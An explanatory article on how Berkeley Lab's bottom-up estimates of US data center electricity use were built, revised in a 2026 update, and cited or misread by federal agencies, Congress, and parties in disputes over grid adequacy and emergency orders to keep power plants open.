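# How Arman Shehabi's data center energy figures were used in AI and energy policy

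## What the 2024 report estimated and how

Arman Shehabi is a staff scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US Department of Energy laboratory in California. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Federal planners, members of Congress, state utility regulators and journalists have since relied on those percentages. The percentages came from a model rather than electricity meters, so how well they support an argument depends on the model's inputs.

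Shehabi is an environmental engineer with a master's degree from Stanford and a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. His Berkeley Lab staff page lists data center energy and water use, electronic waste, and industrial decarbonization among his current subjects.

### The earlier reports and the mandate

The 2024 report was the third of its kind, and Shehabi worked on all three. Congress asked for the first in a 2006 law, and the Environmental Protection Agency convened a team led by Berkeley Lab to write it. The *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) estimated that data centers had used 61 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillions of watt-hours) in 2006, about 1.5% of US electricity consumption. It projected that annual use would reach nearly 100 TWh within five years if trends continued.

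Earlier growth trends did not continue. The second report, with Shehabi as a lead author, estimated consumption at 70 TWh in 2014. According to Berkeley Lab's summary (2016), electricity use grew by 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% from 2005 to 2010, and only about 4% from 2010 to 2014. Cooling had improved, idle servers drew less power, and companies had moved work from many half-empty machines onto fewer busy ones, often in the cloud. The 2016 report projected another 4% of growth, to about 73 TWh in 2020, according to Berkeley Lab's abstract.

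That projection, by contrast, was too low. The 2024 team estimated 76 TWh for 2018, even though it had lowered the 2014 figure from 70 TWh to 58 because of better shipment data and other revisions. At a November 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Context on Data Center Energy Use and Impacts* (2025), Shehabi attributed the plateau to the recession and new efficiencies. He attributed the later surge largely to AI and partly to social media. Both earlier projections had assumed that current practice would continue, but it changed each time.

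Congress requested the third report in the Energy Act of 2020, before the surge had become a political subject. Under the U.S. Code's *Energy efficiency for data center buildings*, which the Act amended, the Secretary of Energy had four years from December 27, 2020 to publish an update. The update had to compare the 2016 projections with data for 2015 to 2019, evaluate water use, and provide new projections through fiscal year 2025. It also had to examine cloud computing, mobile devices, social media and big data, but the law did not mention AI. According to Berkeley Lab's release, the Department of Energy announced the report on December 20, 2024, which was a week before the deadline. The report's projections run to 2028, three years further than the law required.

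### The model, step by step

Very few companies publish how much electricity their data centers use, and the federal energy statistics office, EIA, was still launching voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026 (EIA 2026). Shehabi and colleagues therefore used a bottom-up model, which multiplies the number of installed devices by the power each type draws and then adds the electricity for cooling and power supply. One advantage over adding up developers' requests to utilities is that the model excludes planned projects that have no power provider yet.

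The count starts with yearly figures from the market research firm IDC for servers shipped in the United States. Shipments were between 2.8 and 3.4 million a year from the mid-2000s to 2016 and passed 6.5 million in 2022. For AI servers, the team started with IDC's figures for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A second firm, Omdia, estimated how many servers held two, four or eight GPUs.

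Shipments feed the installed base, meaning the servers switched on in a given year. Each server stays in the count for an assumed lifetime and then drops out:

Installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments this year − shipments one lifetime ago

The team assumed a server lifetime of 4.4 years through 2019, rising to 5.7 years by 2023. From this, it estimated 14 million servers in 2014 and 21 million at the end of 2020, including 1.6 million AI servers.

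Power per server is harder to pin down. The rated power on a specification sheet is the most that all the components could draw at once, and servers rarely if ever reach it. For an AI server the team assumed two states, working and idle:

Average power = (operational power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Utilization here means the share of the year the server spends working. Operational power is 70% of rated power and idle power is 20%. Measurements of servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs support both percentages. These servers averaged 74% of rated power across a set of training runs, and one that Brookhaven National Laboratory measured at idle drew about 18%.

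The utilization values have much less support. The team assumed 80% for servers that train AI models and 40% for servers that do inference, or run finished models for users. The team considered inference too uncertain to model closely and set its utilization at half the training level.

For example, an eight-GPU H100 server has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), so it draws 7.14 kW when active and 2.04 kW when idle. In training it averages 0.8 × 7.14 + 0.2 × 2.04 = 6.12 kW. In inference it averages 0.4 × 7.14 + 0.6 × 2.04 = 4.08 kW. Over a year (8,760 hours), it uses 53.6 megawatt-hours (MWh) for training or 35.7 MWh for inference. Multiplying the rated power by 8,760 hours would give 89.4 MWh, two and a half times the inference figure.

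The last step was to add the electricity used for cooling and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.4 means that overhead adds 40% to the equipment's use. The team simulated PUE for 18 combinations of facility and cooling system, using weather data from 965 stations, and estimated that the national average fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023. The simulations assume that cooling systems run as designed, which the authors acknowledge is rarely true.

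Facilities for AI equipment have a lower power usage effectiveness (PUE) than the average data center. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report: 2025 Update* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) used the same method and estimated their PUE at 1.145 in 2024. At that value, the example server accounts for 61.4 MWh a year in training or 40.9 MWh in inference, including its share of the building's overhead.

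The team made similar calculations for conventional servers, storage drives and network equipment, and summed them:

Total electricity = sum over all equipment of (installed base × average power × 8,760 hours) × PUE

Much of the input data is proprietary, so outsiders cannot reproduce the totals from public sources. In addition to data from IDC and Omdia, the report used Dell'Oro Group data on cooling equipment and S&P Global data on data center locations. Reviewers from about 50 organizations, mostly equipment makers and data center owners and users, answered questions and commented on drafts, which helped the authors check that the estimates were plausible.

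The headline totals exclude cryptocurrency mining. The server shipment data does not cover the specialized machines used for mining, so the authors estimated its energy use in a separate chapter with a different method, working down from the computing power of the global Bitcoin network. One sentence in that chapter describes the mining estimate as an input to the overall model, which could mislead a careful reader, but Smith and colleagues confirm that the 2024 totals left mining out. The omission is large, since the chapter cites for comparison a federal estimate of about 70 TWh for US mining in 2023.

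### The results and the range

Shehabi and colleagues estimated that US data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 (1.9% of US electricity) and 176 TWh in 2023 (4.4%). Servers with GPUs used under 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. Conventional servers still used more, at nearly 60 TWh, so the 4.4% covers all data center computing, not just AI. The report also gave water and carbon figures.

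For 2028 the authors offered a range of 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7% to 12.0% of forecast US consumption. Four things vary between the two ends:

- GPU shipments follow either an older, lower IDC forecast or a newer, higher one.
- Operational power runs from 60% to 80% of rated power.
- Utilization runs from 75% to 85% in training and from 37.5% to 42.5% in inference.
- PUE moves 10% either way for each type of facility, which gives a national average between 1.15 and 1.35.

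The low estimate uses the lowest value for each of these, and the high estimate uses the highest. The published components roughly reproduce both totals. Servers use 240 TWh in the low case and 380 TWh in the high case, and storage and networks add about 45 TWh. Multiplying by the PUE values gives (240 + 45) × 1.15, or about 328 TWh, and (380 + 45) × 1.35, or about 574 TWh. The difference between the two PUE values alone accounts for 57 to 85 TWh.

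Electricity use would reach either end of the range only if all the inputs erred in the same direction. The report gave no probabilities or central value for the range, so the midpoint of about 450 TWh is a reader's calculation, not the report's forecast. Actual use could also fall outside the range, which reflects only the variation the authors chose to allow, and they allowed very little for inference utilization.

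Dividing 325 TWh by 6.7% and 580 TWh by 12.0% gives nearly the same national total, roughly 4,840 TWh, so the spread in the percentages comes almost entirely from the data center estimates. Berkeley Lab's release instead attributed the spread to how much the rest of the economy might grow, which would also change the share.

### From terawatt-hours to gigawatts

The model produces annual electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh), but power planners work in gigawatts (GW), as the Department of Energy later did with its 50 GW assumption. The first step in converting TWh to GW is to divide by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives an average load of about 66 GW for 580 TWh and about 37 GW for 325 TWh.

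Data center operators request more power from the grid than they use on average, because they need spare equipment and room for peaks and maintenance. For the second step, Shehabi and colleagues assumed that average load is 50% of capacity, which doubles the figures to 132 GW and 74 GW. They called the result "total power demand", which readers can easily mistake for the load actually on the grid.

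The 50% utilization rate is a rough figure. Smith and colleagues write that the actual utilization of this capacity, which they call interconnection capacity, "is not well documented" and that the industry is trying to raise it. At 70% utilization, the same 580 TWh would need about 95 GW of capacity instead of 132. Smith and colleagues add that the generation a grid must build for new loads does not simply equal the capacity that data centers request, and that some facilities may build their own plants and not connect to the grid.

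The reverse conversion, from capacity to consumption, is no more reliable. Smith (2025), in slides also titled *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, warned that the nameplate capacity the industry tends to quote does not necessarily correspond to peak load, or to any value from which one could estimate consumption.

### What the 2025 Update changed

Berkeley Lab published the 2025 Update in June 2026, with Sarah Smith as first author and Shehabi as a co-author. The update uses the same model with newer inputs, so it tests the earlier assumptions but does not compare the totals with meter readings.

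Smith and colleagues estimated that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, which is at the low end of the 2024 report's projection for that year. They also slightly lowered the estimates for earlier years. Their estimate of 14% growth from 2023 to 2024 implies about 168 TWh for 2023, compared with 176 TWh in the 2024 report, the basis for its well-known figure of 4.4% of US electricity.

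Unlike the 2024 report, the later one gives a central estimate, called the Reference Case. It is 464 TWh for 2028, near the middle of the 2024 report's range, and 649 TWh for 2030, or 11.8% of forecast US electricity consumption. Setting all the uncertain inputs to lower the estimate, or all of them to raise it, as in 2024, gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh for 2030, or 9.5% to 15.3%.

| Estimate | Electricity (TWh a year) | Average load (GW) | Capacity at 50% utilization (GW) |
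|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Shehabi and colleagues | 176 | 20 | 40 |
| 2028 low, Shehabi and colleagues | 325 | 37 | 74 |
| 2028 high, Shehabi and colleagues | 580 | 66 | 132 |
| 2028 reference, Smith and colleagues | 464 | 53 | 106 |
| 2030 reference, Smith and colleagues | 649 | 74 | 148 |

The 2028 reference value is close to the old midpoint, despite large revisions to the underlying inputs. One revision reflects new chip forecasts from IDC and Omdia, which now expect far fewer units than before but higher revenue. Some unit forecasts for 2030 have fallen by as much as half. The market has moved to fewer, more expensive and more powerful processors. The update also counts custom AI chips such as Google's, which the earlier shipment data missed. It may overcount them, since IDC uses their worldwide shipments as its US forecast even though Google, for one, also runs its chips abroad.

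Using a broadly similar method and data from early 2025, the International Energy Agency projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than in the Reference Case. Smith and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about shipments.

The other large revision lowered inference utilization from 40% to a level that reaches 20% by 2030, far below the earlier range's minimum of 37.5%. Industry experts had told the team that operators install enough servers for the busiest hours, so many are lightly used the rest of the time. Halving utilization cuts the average power of the H100 server in the example by only a quarter, from 4.08 kW to 3.06 kW, because the server keeps drawing power when idle.

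The new model also attributes a larger share of AI servers' electricity to inference. The 2024 team had expected training to use slightly more than half of that electricity by 2028. The update puts training at about 35% of AI server power in 2024 and roughly 20% in 2030.

Smith and colleagues varied the assumptions in four separate scenarios for 2030 to see which matter most. Cutting AI chip shipments by 15% lowers total consumption by 10.8%, and shortening the chips' average life from five years to four lowers it by 9.1%. Raising shipments of custom chips by 15% adds only 2.4%. Raising both idle power (as a share of rated power) and utilization for inference from 20% to 30% has the largest effect, increasing consumption by 20.6% to 782 TWh. The example server would then average 4.28 kW, slightly more than under the 2024 assumptions.

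The evidence does not settle which values are right. Some industry experts suggested that idle power could reach 50% of rated power where operators keep servers ready for quick responses. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported the original 20% but did not confirm that it holds once customers run the machines. Several experts agreed that the old utilization figure was too high, but the authors found no data to verify a new one.

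The high-inference scenario has the same servers and the same 148 GW of interconnection capacity as the Reference Case, but that capacity would run at about 60% utilization instead of 50%.

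## Use by the Department of Energy and the White House

Two administrations with opposing energy policies have relied on Berkeley Lab's figures. Under President Biden, the Department of Energy and the White House used them to argue for clean power. Under President Trump, the Department cited the same 2024 report in a study it used to argue against closing coal and gas plants. The figures estimate demand and do not show which energy sources should meet it.

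### The December 2024 announcement

The Department of Energy funded the 2024 report and announced it a month before President Biden left office. In the press release, *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024), Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said, "We can meet this growth with clean energy." The Department listed programs it said would help, including ones for on-site power and storage, advanced nuclear and geothermal plants, and the reuse of retired coal sites for data centers.

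In the release, the Department gave the percentages correctly but worded the terawatt-hour figures carelessly. It wrote that data center use had climbed to 176 TWh in 2023 and that the report "estimates an increase between 325 to 580 TWh by 2028". Those numbers are totals for 2028, and the projected increase was 149 to 404 TWh. A reader who took the totals as growth would expect use to reach 501 to 756 TWh. The Department also wrote that "load growth has tripled over the past decade", but the load itself had tripled, from 58 TWh to 176 TWh.

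Berkeley Lab adapted the release for its own website, kept both mistakes and added another. It attributed the spread from 6.7% to 12% to "how much the rest of the economy grows", although both percentages were calculated from nearly the same national total. If data centers were certain to use 450 TWh, national electricity consumption would have to range from 3,750 to 6,700 TWh to produce those shares. It was only about 4,000 TWh in 2023.

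### The White House papers

In January 2025 the Biden White House published a paper on power and permitting for AI, the same day the president signed an executive order on AI infrastructure. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) cites the 2024 report and attributes its figures to the Department of Energy. The summary gives the forecast as "~7-12% of U.S. energy consumption by 2028", but the percentages refer to electricity. Total energy also includes fuel burned in vehicles, furnaces and factories, so data centers' share of it would be much smaller.

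A table in the same paper changes the forecast's year to 2030 and lists it beside a 9% estimate from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that utilities fund. The table also gives the terawatt-hours as "N/A", although Berkeley Lab had published them. The change of year makes the forecast look lower than it was. Berkeley Lab's own estimate for 2030, in the 2025 Update, was 9.5% to 15.3%.

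The paper explained the uncertainty better than Berkeley Lab's release did. The White House said forecasts varied because of the pace of AI demand, progress in efficiency, and outsiders' lack of knowledge about companies' plans. It recommended that the government measure current use, track new data centers and improve how it collects data.

The Trump administration's economists made the most careful federal use of the figures. *The Economic Benefits of Unleashing American Energy*, published by the Council of Economic Advisers in July 2025, subtracted the 2023 level and correctly gave the projected growth as about 150 to 400 TWh. The council also used the 2024 report to check higher industry estimates, which suggested that data centers would need up to 47 GW of new generating capacity through 2030. It called that figure "likely an upper bound" because the investment bank Goldman Sachs had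 assumed more growth in data center demand than Berkeley Lab had.

The council's headline estimate about electricity prices was that they could be 9% to 58% higher in 2030 if cheap new supply did not arrive. That estimate, however, relies on Goldman's forecast of total US demand, not on Berkeley Lab's figures.

Some federal planning did not use the figures. In April 2025 the Department of Energy asked developers for ideas about building data centers on 16 federal sites. Its web page for the *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information* refers to growing demand for data centers but does not cite Berkeley Lab or give an estimate of that demand.

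### How the Department arrived at 50 GW

The most consequential federal use of the 2024 report was in a study of blackout risk. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Department, through Executive Order 14262, to develop a single method for finding regions with too little spare generating capacity, and then use it to identify critical power plants and keep them from closing. The Department published the results on July 7 as the *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025). Resource adequacy means having enough supply to meet demand at all hours.

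The Department assumed in its study that the grid would have to serve 50 GW of new data center load by 2030. It called this figure a "national midpoint assumption" and wrote that it aligned with "central projections" from EPRI and Berkeley Lab. But Berkeley Lab's 2024 report had no central projection, and its estimates stopped at 2028, as the Department noted in a later passage.

A bar chart in the study compares the 50 GW with other forecasts of "load additions" from 2024 to 2030. It appears to show 33 GW for Berkeley Lab's low case and 68 GW for its high case. Their midpoint is 50.5 GW, which may be what the Department meant by a central projection. Berkeley Lab's own projection was much lower, at 149 to 404 TWh of growth from 2023 to 2028, or 17 to 46 GW of average load.

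| Data center load | Low (GW) | Middle (GW) | High (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 report, growth from 2023 to 2028 | 17 | 32 | 46 |
| 2024 report, total in 2028 | 37 | 52 | 66 |
| Department's chart, Berkeley Lab "additions" from 2024 to 2030 | 33 | 51 | 68 |
| 2025 Update, growth from 2024 to 2030 | 38 | 52 | 74 |

The middle values in the first three rows are simple midpoints, and the last is the 2025 Update's Reference Case.

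The chart's bars are closer to Berkeley Lab's totals for 2028 than to the growth it projected, which suggests that someone may have entered totals as additions. If so, the Department should first have subtracted the roughly 20 GW that data centers were already using. The study's wording does not settle this, because the Department describes the range of forecasts as "incremental" use in the summary but as electricity demand in 2030, in terms of "average load", in the section on load modeling.

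The Department may instead have extended Berkeley Lab's two cases to 2030. If it added the same number of terawatt-hours each year, the additions from 2024 to 2030 would be about 20 and 55 GW. If it kept the same percentage growth, they would be about 25 and 81 GW. Neither pair matches the bars, and the section on load modeling does not explain the conversion.

The Department also described the 50 GW as the median "across major studies". The chart has eight outside forecasts, but four are EPRI scenarios and two are Berkeley Lab's, so the 50 GW is a median of scenarios rather than studies. EPRI's medium scenario is 38 GW, and its scenario closest to 50 GW is labeled "high". In its list of methods, the Department credits the added data center load to EPRI and S&P but not to Berkeley Lab. The Department therefore seems to have used the 2024 report as support for the number rather than as its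 source.

Although the 2024 report was poor evidence for the 50 GW assumption, the figure may turn out to be about right for 2030. The later estimates by Smith and colleagues imply growth of 52 GW from 2024 to 2030 in the Reference Case. The Department assigned about 15 GW of new data center demand to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, but PJM's chief executive forecast 30 GW by 2030, according to *DOE plays out worst-case scenarios for US grid* (Behr, 2025).

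It was also hard to reconcile with the Council of Economic Advisers' view, published the same month, that 47 GW of new generating capacity was a likely upper limit. Serving 50 GW of average load takes more than 50 GW of capacity, because plants break down and need maintenance.

### From 50 GW to a hundredfold rise in outages

The Department of Energy added the 50 GW of data center load to 51 GW of growth from other users. It then simulated the grid hour by hour under 12 different years of weather and counted the hours in which some demand would go unmet. In the current system there were 8.1 such hours in an average year. The study had two main cases for 2030:

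- If all announced plant closures went ahead, the count rose to 817.7 hours. This is the source of the Department's claim that the risk of outages would increase a hundredfold.
- If no plants closed, the count rose to 269.9 hours, about 33 times the current level.

By this measure, the hours of shortage would rise a hundredfold with plant closures and 33-fold without them. The 33-fold increase reflects growing demand and the limited new supply that the Department allowed for. PJM would still average 214 hours of shortage a year if every plant stayed open.

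The count also doesn't measure how severe each shortage is. The Department's other measure, the share of annual demand that goes unmet, rose from 0.0005% to 0.0465% in the case with closures. This is also close to a hundredfold increase. The new share is well above the Department's limit of 0.002%, but it is still less than a twentieth of one percent of demand.

It is impossible to tell how much of the result depends on the 50 GW assumption, because the Department used the same data center load in every 2030 case. Its calculations of missing supply give a rough idea. With no closures, it estimated that 23 GW of perfectly reliable new capacity, nearly all of it in PJM and Texas, would bring every region within the limit. The 50 GW assumption is 18 GW above the midpoint of Berkeley Lab's projected growth, which is 32 GW. The 18 GW and 23 GW figures are not directly comparable, since shortages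 depend on where the load is, but 18 GW less load could plausibly have changed the findings. A run with 30 GW of new data center load would have shown how much the assumption mattered.

In the study, average peak demand in 2030 is 889 GW with the new data centers and 826 GW without them, which implies that they add 63 GW at the peak, not 50. In a fact sheet released with the study, *The Department Of Energy's Resource Adequacy Report Affirms The Energy Emergency* (2025), the Department wrote that the country needed 100 GW of new supply for peak hours, of which 50 GW was "directly attributable to data centers". The fact sheet thus used the 50 GW, originally a figure for average load, as a requirement for peak supply.

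The Department wrote in its methods section that the unmet demand represents "unrealizable AI and data center load growth", and does not mean that grid operators would let new load endanger the system. Many of the simulated shortages would therefore be data centers that never got a connection, rather than blackouts for existing customers. The Department nevertheless presented the result in its executive summary as a hundredfold increase in the "Risk of Power Outages".

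### The argument over supply

Critics mostly accepted the 50 GW figure and disputed the study's assumptions about power plants. The energy consultancy GridLab (2025) called the overall load growth "very aggressive" but "not necessarily unreasonable". An executive at one of the trade groups that opposed the study told Utility Dive that the load assumptions were plausible, though well above some other credible estimates.

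The critics' main complaint was that the Department counted uncertain plant closures but left out uncertain new plants. It assumed that 104 GW of capacity would close by 2030, including plants whose owners had announced a closure but not formally notified the grid operator. For new supply, it counted only the most advanced projects, such as those with a signed grid connection agreement.

GridLab found that plant owners' filings with EIA listed 52 GW of retirements by 2030, half of the Department's figure. The total for new capacity was close to the Department's 209 GW, but it included more gas plants (35 GW, compared with 20 GW in the Department's study) and more batteries (53 GW, compared with 31 GW). Gas plants and batteries can supply power on demand, so they do more to prevent shortages than the same capacity of solar panels.

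In August 2025, three clean energy trade groups, the American Clean Power Association, Advanced Energy United and ACORE, made a longer case in their *Request for Rehearing of the Clean Energy Organizations*. They pointed out that the study included almost no new supply after 2026, even though demand kept growing. It also left out two nuclear plants that their owners planned to restart before 2030, Palisades in Michigan and Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The groups also argued that high prices in a tighter market would lead developers to build and owners to postpone closures, and that state regulators would require utilities to replace lost capacity. If supply did stall in 2026, they argued, fewer data centers would open.

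The groups objected that the Department treated data centers as a fixed load, even though operators could cut their use or switch to backup generators for the few hours when the grid is short of power. They noted that the White House's AI Action Plan, published two weeks after the study, called for exploring this kind of flexibility. GridLab cited a Duke University study that found the existing grid had room for 100 GW of large new loads if they were flexible. That finding depends on data center operators agreeing to cut back, and they have a reason to refuse because doing so could leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

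The trade groups that criticized the study have commercial interests, and told the Department that keeping old plants open would displace their members' projects or reduce their revenue. But public bodies and people outside the clean energy industry raised similar objections. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, wrote in its *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing* (2025) that the study "manufactures a data center problem into a resource adequacy problem". Kent Chandler, a former chair of Kentucky's utility commission, said that the study relied on a single scenario with little supply growth. In the R Street Institute's *Clean Energy Groups Seek Rehearing on DOE Resource Adequacy Report*, Chandler said that the scenario might show where the industry was falling short, but could not justify keeping every plant open at any cost.

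The Department's case for delaying plant closures also has support. It argued that a data center takes 18 months to build, while adding the generation to serve it takes more than three times as long. If demand is growing quickly and new plants are slow to arrive, closing old ones is risky and hard to reverse. According to Behr, power industry leaders at a federal conference in June 2025 had similarly concluded that they should "keep what we have" until the size of the AI boom was clear. This argument doesn't depend on the hundredfold figure, because it requires only fast growth in demand, which Berkeley Lab's low case already provides.

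### Emergency orders

The dispute matters because Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department order power plants to keep running in an emergency. Before 2025, the Department had mostly used this power for short periods during storms and heat waves. In May 2025, it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania to stay open past their planned closing dates. In the Eddystone order, the Department said it would use its forthcoming method to evaluate the units further.

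Both orders came before the study, so the 50 GW assumption cannot have been their original basis. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel called the study an after-the-fact justification for the orders. The American Clean Power Association, Advanced Energy United and ACORE argued that it did not justify them. By the Department's own thresholds, every region except Texas has adequate supply today. They wrote that a shortage forecast for 2030 is neither sudden nor unexpected, and that keeping a plant open until then would take 18 consecutive 90-day orders. According to Utility Dive, the consulting firm Grid Strategies estimated that keeping fossil fuel plants open in this way could cost customers $3.1 billion a year by 2028.

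The trade groups filed their request on August 6, and the Department had 30 days to respond. On August 27 it issued a new order for Eddystone. Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) and consumer advocates from three other states challenged that order as well. The finding they quote cites a shortage of generating facilities, "resource adequacy concerns, and other causes", but gives no figure for data center demand.

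## Use in Congress and before state utility commissions

Congress requested the 2024 report, and members of both parties and their witnesses have since quoted it to support quite different policies. They usually included the high estimate of 12% but often left out the low estimate of 6.7%. State utility commissions have less use for a national number, because they must decide what a particular utility should build and which customers should pay for it.

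### House hearings

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened a subcommittee hearing on April 1, 2025, by saying the Department of Energy had forecast that data centers' share of U.S. electricity use would rise from 4.4% to "between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028" (House Oversight Committee, transcript of *America's AI Moonshot*, 2025). He called this growth "astounding" and said it had worrying implications for power generation, but he did not use it to argue for a particular bill.

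Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that data centers' power use would more than double in five years, and argued for environmental safeguards. Frost named no source. Berkeley Lab projected that consumption in 2028 would be 1.8 to 3.3 times the 2023 level, a range that includes a doubling.

Eight days later David Turk, who had been deputy energy secretary under President Biden, testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*, he wrote that data centers' share of electricity "is projected to reach as high as 12%" by 2028. He gave the full range from the same model, 6.7% to 12%, only in his full statement, where he also called Berkeley Lab's work the "most rigorous, bottom-up estimate" of the new demand.

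Turk wanted Congress to keep the tax credits for clean electricity, along with federal grants and loans. He also called for faster permits for power plants and transmission lines, and for partnerships with companies, possibly including data centers on federal land. He argued that solar, wind and storage were the quickest way to power new data centers, and that repealing two of the tax credits would cost the average household $140 to $220 a year.

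The choice between the low and high estimates matters to that argument. Turk quoted an EIA forecast that solar generation would rise by 73 TWh in 2025 and 54 TWh in 2026. Data centers would need about 30 TWh more each year in Berkeley Lab's low case and about 81 TWh more in its high case. On annual totals, the added solar generation would cover that growth in the low case but not in the high case. This comparison overstates how much of the growth solar could meet, because solar produces nothing at night and other customers' demand is also growing.

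Turk also told the committee that not all of the 4.4% was for AI, and gave cryptocurrency mining and Netflix as examples of other uses. He was wrong about mining, which Berkeley Lab left out of the total, but the total does include streaming.

According to the energy news outlet Latitude Media, members had cited similar percentages at an earlier hearing of the same committee's energy subcommittee. The estimates were that data centers would soon use 9% to 12% of the country's electricity and that load would grow by 5% to 20% a year. The hearing apparently took place in 2024, since Latitude Media refers to Georgia Power's 2023 plan as last year's. If so, it came before Berkeley Lab published its report, and the 12% figure came from another source.

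The witnesses were more worried about the data used in the forecasts. "Bad data means bad predictions," said Philip Dion of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities. He said utilities and technology companies would both have to share information, possibly under nondisclosure agreements. Tom Hassenboehler, a former chief counsel to the committee, called accurate projections of data center load a "top, critical issue".

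### The Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service, which prepares nonpartisan briefings for members of Congress, gave the 2023 figures as 176 TWh and 4.4% in the January 2026 version of *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, and noted that they exclude cryptocurrency. It repeated the figures in its May update.

According to the January summary, consumption "could double or triple" by 2028, accounting for "up to 12%" of US electricity. "Double" is a fair rounding of the low case, but the percentage covers only the high case, so a staff member who copied only the percentage would leave out the low end of the range.

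The paper may also lead readers to overestimate cooling's share of electricity use. It puts computing equipment at "roughly one-half or greater" of a data center's power demand and gives an industry estimate of 38% to 40% for cooling. Berkeley Lab's average power usage effectiveness of 1.4 for 2023 implies that computing equipment used about 71% of the electricity, leaving 29% for cooling and all other overhead. Legislators who relied on the higher cooling share would overestimate how much electricity rules on cooling equipment could save.

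According to the paper, energy use within data centers "is not well described nationally". In a pilot survey that EIA reported on in 2021, it approached 50 facilities and got nine responses.

### Masanet's case for federal data

Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, discussed that problem before a House Science subcommittee on February 24, 2026. He co-wrote the 2024 report and had helped lead the 2007 study that began the series. The hearing was mainly about building data centers faster. Davidson (2026), in *Lawmakers split on speeding up data center permitting*, reported that Republicans, including the subcommittee's chair, Rich McCormick of Georgia, appeared ready to press ahead with permitting changes.

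Masanet told members that the country could not confidently say how much power and water the AI boom would require, according to the Bren School, the environmental school where he teaches. He did not offer a new forecast. Most operators publish no electricity or water figures for individual facilities. Masanet named three partial exceptions: Apple discloses electricity use, Meta discloses electricity use and water withdrawals, and Google discloses water withdrawals and consumption. Other companies publish totals for a region or the whole business, or nothing. Google's head of energy and sustainability policy, Marsden Hanna, testified at the same hearing, according to the witness list in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Powering America's AI Future*.

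The figures that companies do release come late, usually in annual reports on the previous year. Masanet considered this a serious problem because the cooling systems, on-site power plants and server racks at new sites differ from those of even two years ago. An analyst who calibrates a model on last year's buildings may misestimate the energy use of this year's.

Nondisclosure agreements between operators, utilities and local governments hide many details of projects still in planning. Dion had suggested such agreements to let companies share data with utilities, and they may serve that purpose. But they keep the same data from researchers, and from towns that must decide whether to approve a project without knowing how much it will take from the local grid or watershed.

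The last gap Masanet identified concerned AI tools' effects elsewhere in the economy, where they could reduce or increase energy use. He cited an independent analysis that found weak evidence for many corporate claims of environmental benefit, and he wanted agreed standards for measuring AI's effects. Berkeley Lab's model does not cover these effects because it counts only the electricity that data centers use.

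Masanet proposed that the federal government treat data centers as it treats other large energy users. EIA and the Census Bureau have for decades collected data from other major sectors and published it with the names removed. Many US operators already report facility-level data in Europe under the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive. Masanet cited the cement industry's own program, Getting the Numbers Right, as evidence that companies can share data without giving up trade secrets. He also argued that collecting the data would support innovation as well as oversight, because open data would help outsiders develop better forecasts, technologies and ways of running the grid.

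Facility data would most help improve the weakest part of the Berkeley Lab model, its assumptions about how much power each server draws. If EIA knew a site's annual electricity use and which servers were installed there, analysts could work out how much each server actually draws. The 2025 Update's total for 2030 was most sensitive to these assumptions.

The Bren School gave only the top of the range in its account of the hearing, writing that data centers could reach "up to 12 percent" by 2028, but it did say that this was a high-growth scenario.

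### From a letter to a proposed survey

A month after Masanet testified, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made much the same request. In a letter released by Warren's office (2026), they urged EIA to require annual reports from data centers and other large loads. They cited the 2024 report only in a footnote, to support the statement that data centers need "enormous amounts of energy", and gave none of its percentages.

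The request did not depend on them. The senators wanted hourly, annual and peak consumption, the prices data centers pay, their security deposits, the split between AI servers and ordinary cloud computing, and the cost of any grid upgrades. They also wanted to check whether seven technology companies were keeping a pledge, signed at the White House that month, to pay for the power and infrastructure they need. They argued that a 1974 law already allowed EIA to demand such information. The Clean Cloud Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would amend the Clean Air Act to give EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency separate authority.

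In its April 9 reply, EIA (2026) agreed that it should develop a mandatory national survey but wanted to test the questions first. It had begun voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area, and planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September.

On November 27 EIA proposed an annual survey of every data center with at least 1 megawatt (MW) of computing capacity. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, which would cost respondents about $1.16 million in total, or roughly $830 each. The notice does not list the questions. It also does not make clear whether companies would have to answer, which is important because nine of the 50 facilities in the earlier pilot responded.

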